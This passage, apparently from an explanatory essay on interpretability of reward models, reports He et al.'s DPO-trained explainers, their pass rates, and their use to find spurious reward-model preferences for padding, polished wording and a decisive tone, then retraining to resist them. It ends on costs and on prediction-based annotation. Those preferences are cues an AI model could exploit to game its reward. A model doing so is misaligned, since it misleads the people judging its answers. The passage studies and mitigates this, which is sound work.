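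He et al. tested three explainers on three reward models. In one combination, DPO raised the share of reasons that passed in both directions from 32.3% to 48.4%. GPT-4o, which had written the explainer's SFT examples, scored 35.6%. Across all nine combinations, the improvement ranged from about 5 to 16 points. Some improvement was likely because the same kind of test had produced the training pairs, although this one used new texts and a different model for the rewriting. Even after DPO, more than half of the proposed reasons failed. A rewrite can also change more than the intended feature, and a feature can pass the test without being the main reason for the original gap.

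The method can help developers find surface cues that a reward model has learned from annotators. For one reward model, He and colleagues identified six suspicious preferences, including those for padding, polished wording and a decisive tone. They added these features to rejected texts and retrained the reward model on the new pairs. Its score on a test of resistance to such cues rose from 70.2 to 78.7, which was 2.5 points higher than the 76.2 it reached after retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data.

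Reward models are unusually convenient to explain because each experiment needs only a new score. To explain a language model's open-ended behaviour, Karvonen and colleagues needed many responses to each edited prompt. Even so, an investigation cost about $1 to $2 in fees for the investigating model, which is less than paying a lawyer $100 an hour to make a two-minute choice.

In such experiments, people could make predictions instead of stating preferences. A developer could take two explanations of the same answer, show each to different annotators, ask them to predict the model's behaviour, and mark as chosen the explanation that led to more correct predictions. This would probably take many predictions per pair, since explanations barely changed people's accuracy in Hong and Roth's study. Asking annotators how well they now understand the model would be much cheaper, but in that study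 people's confidence rose far more than their accuracy.
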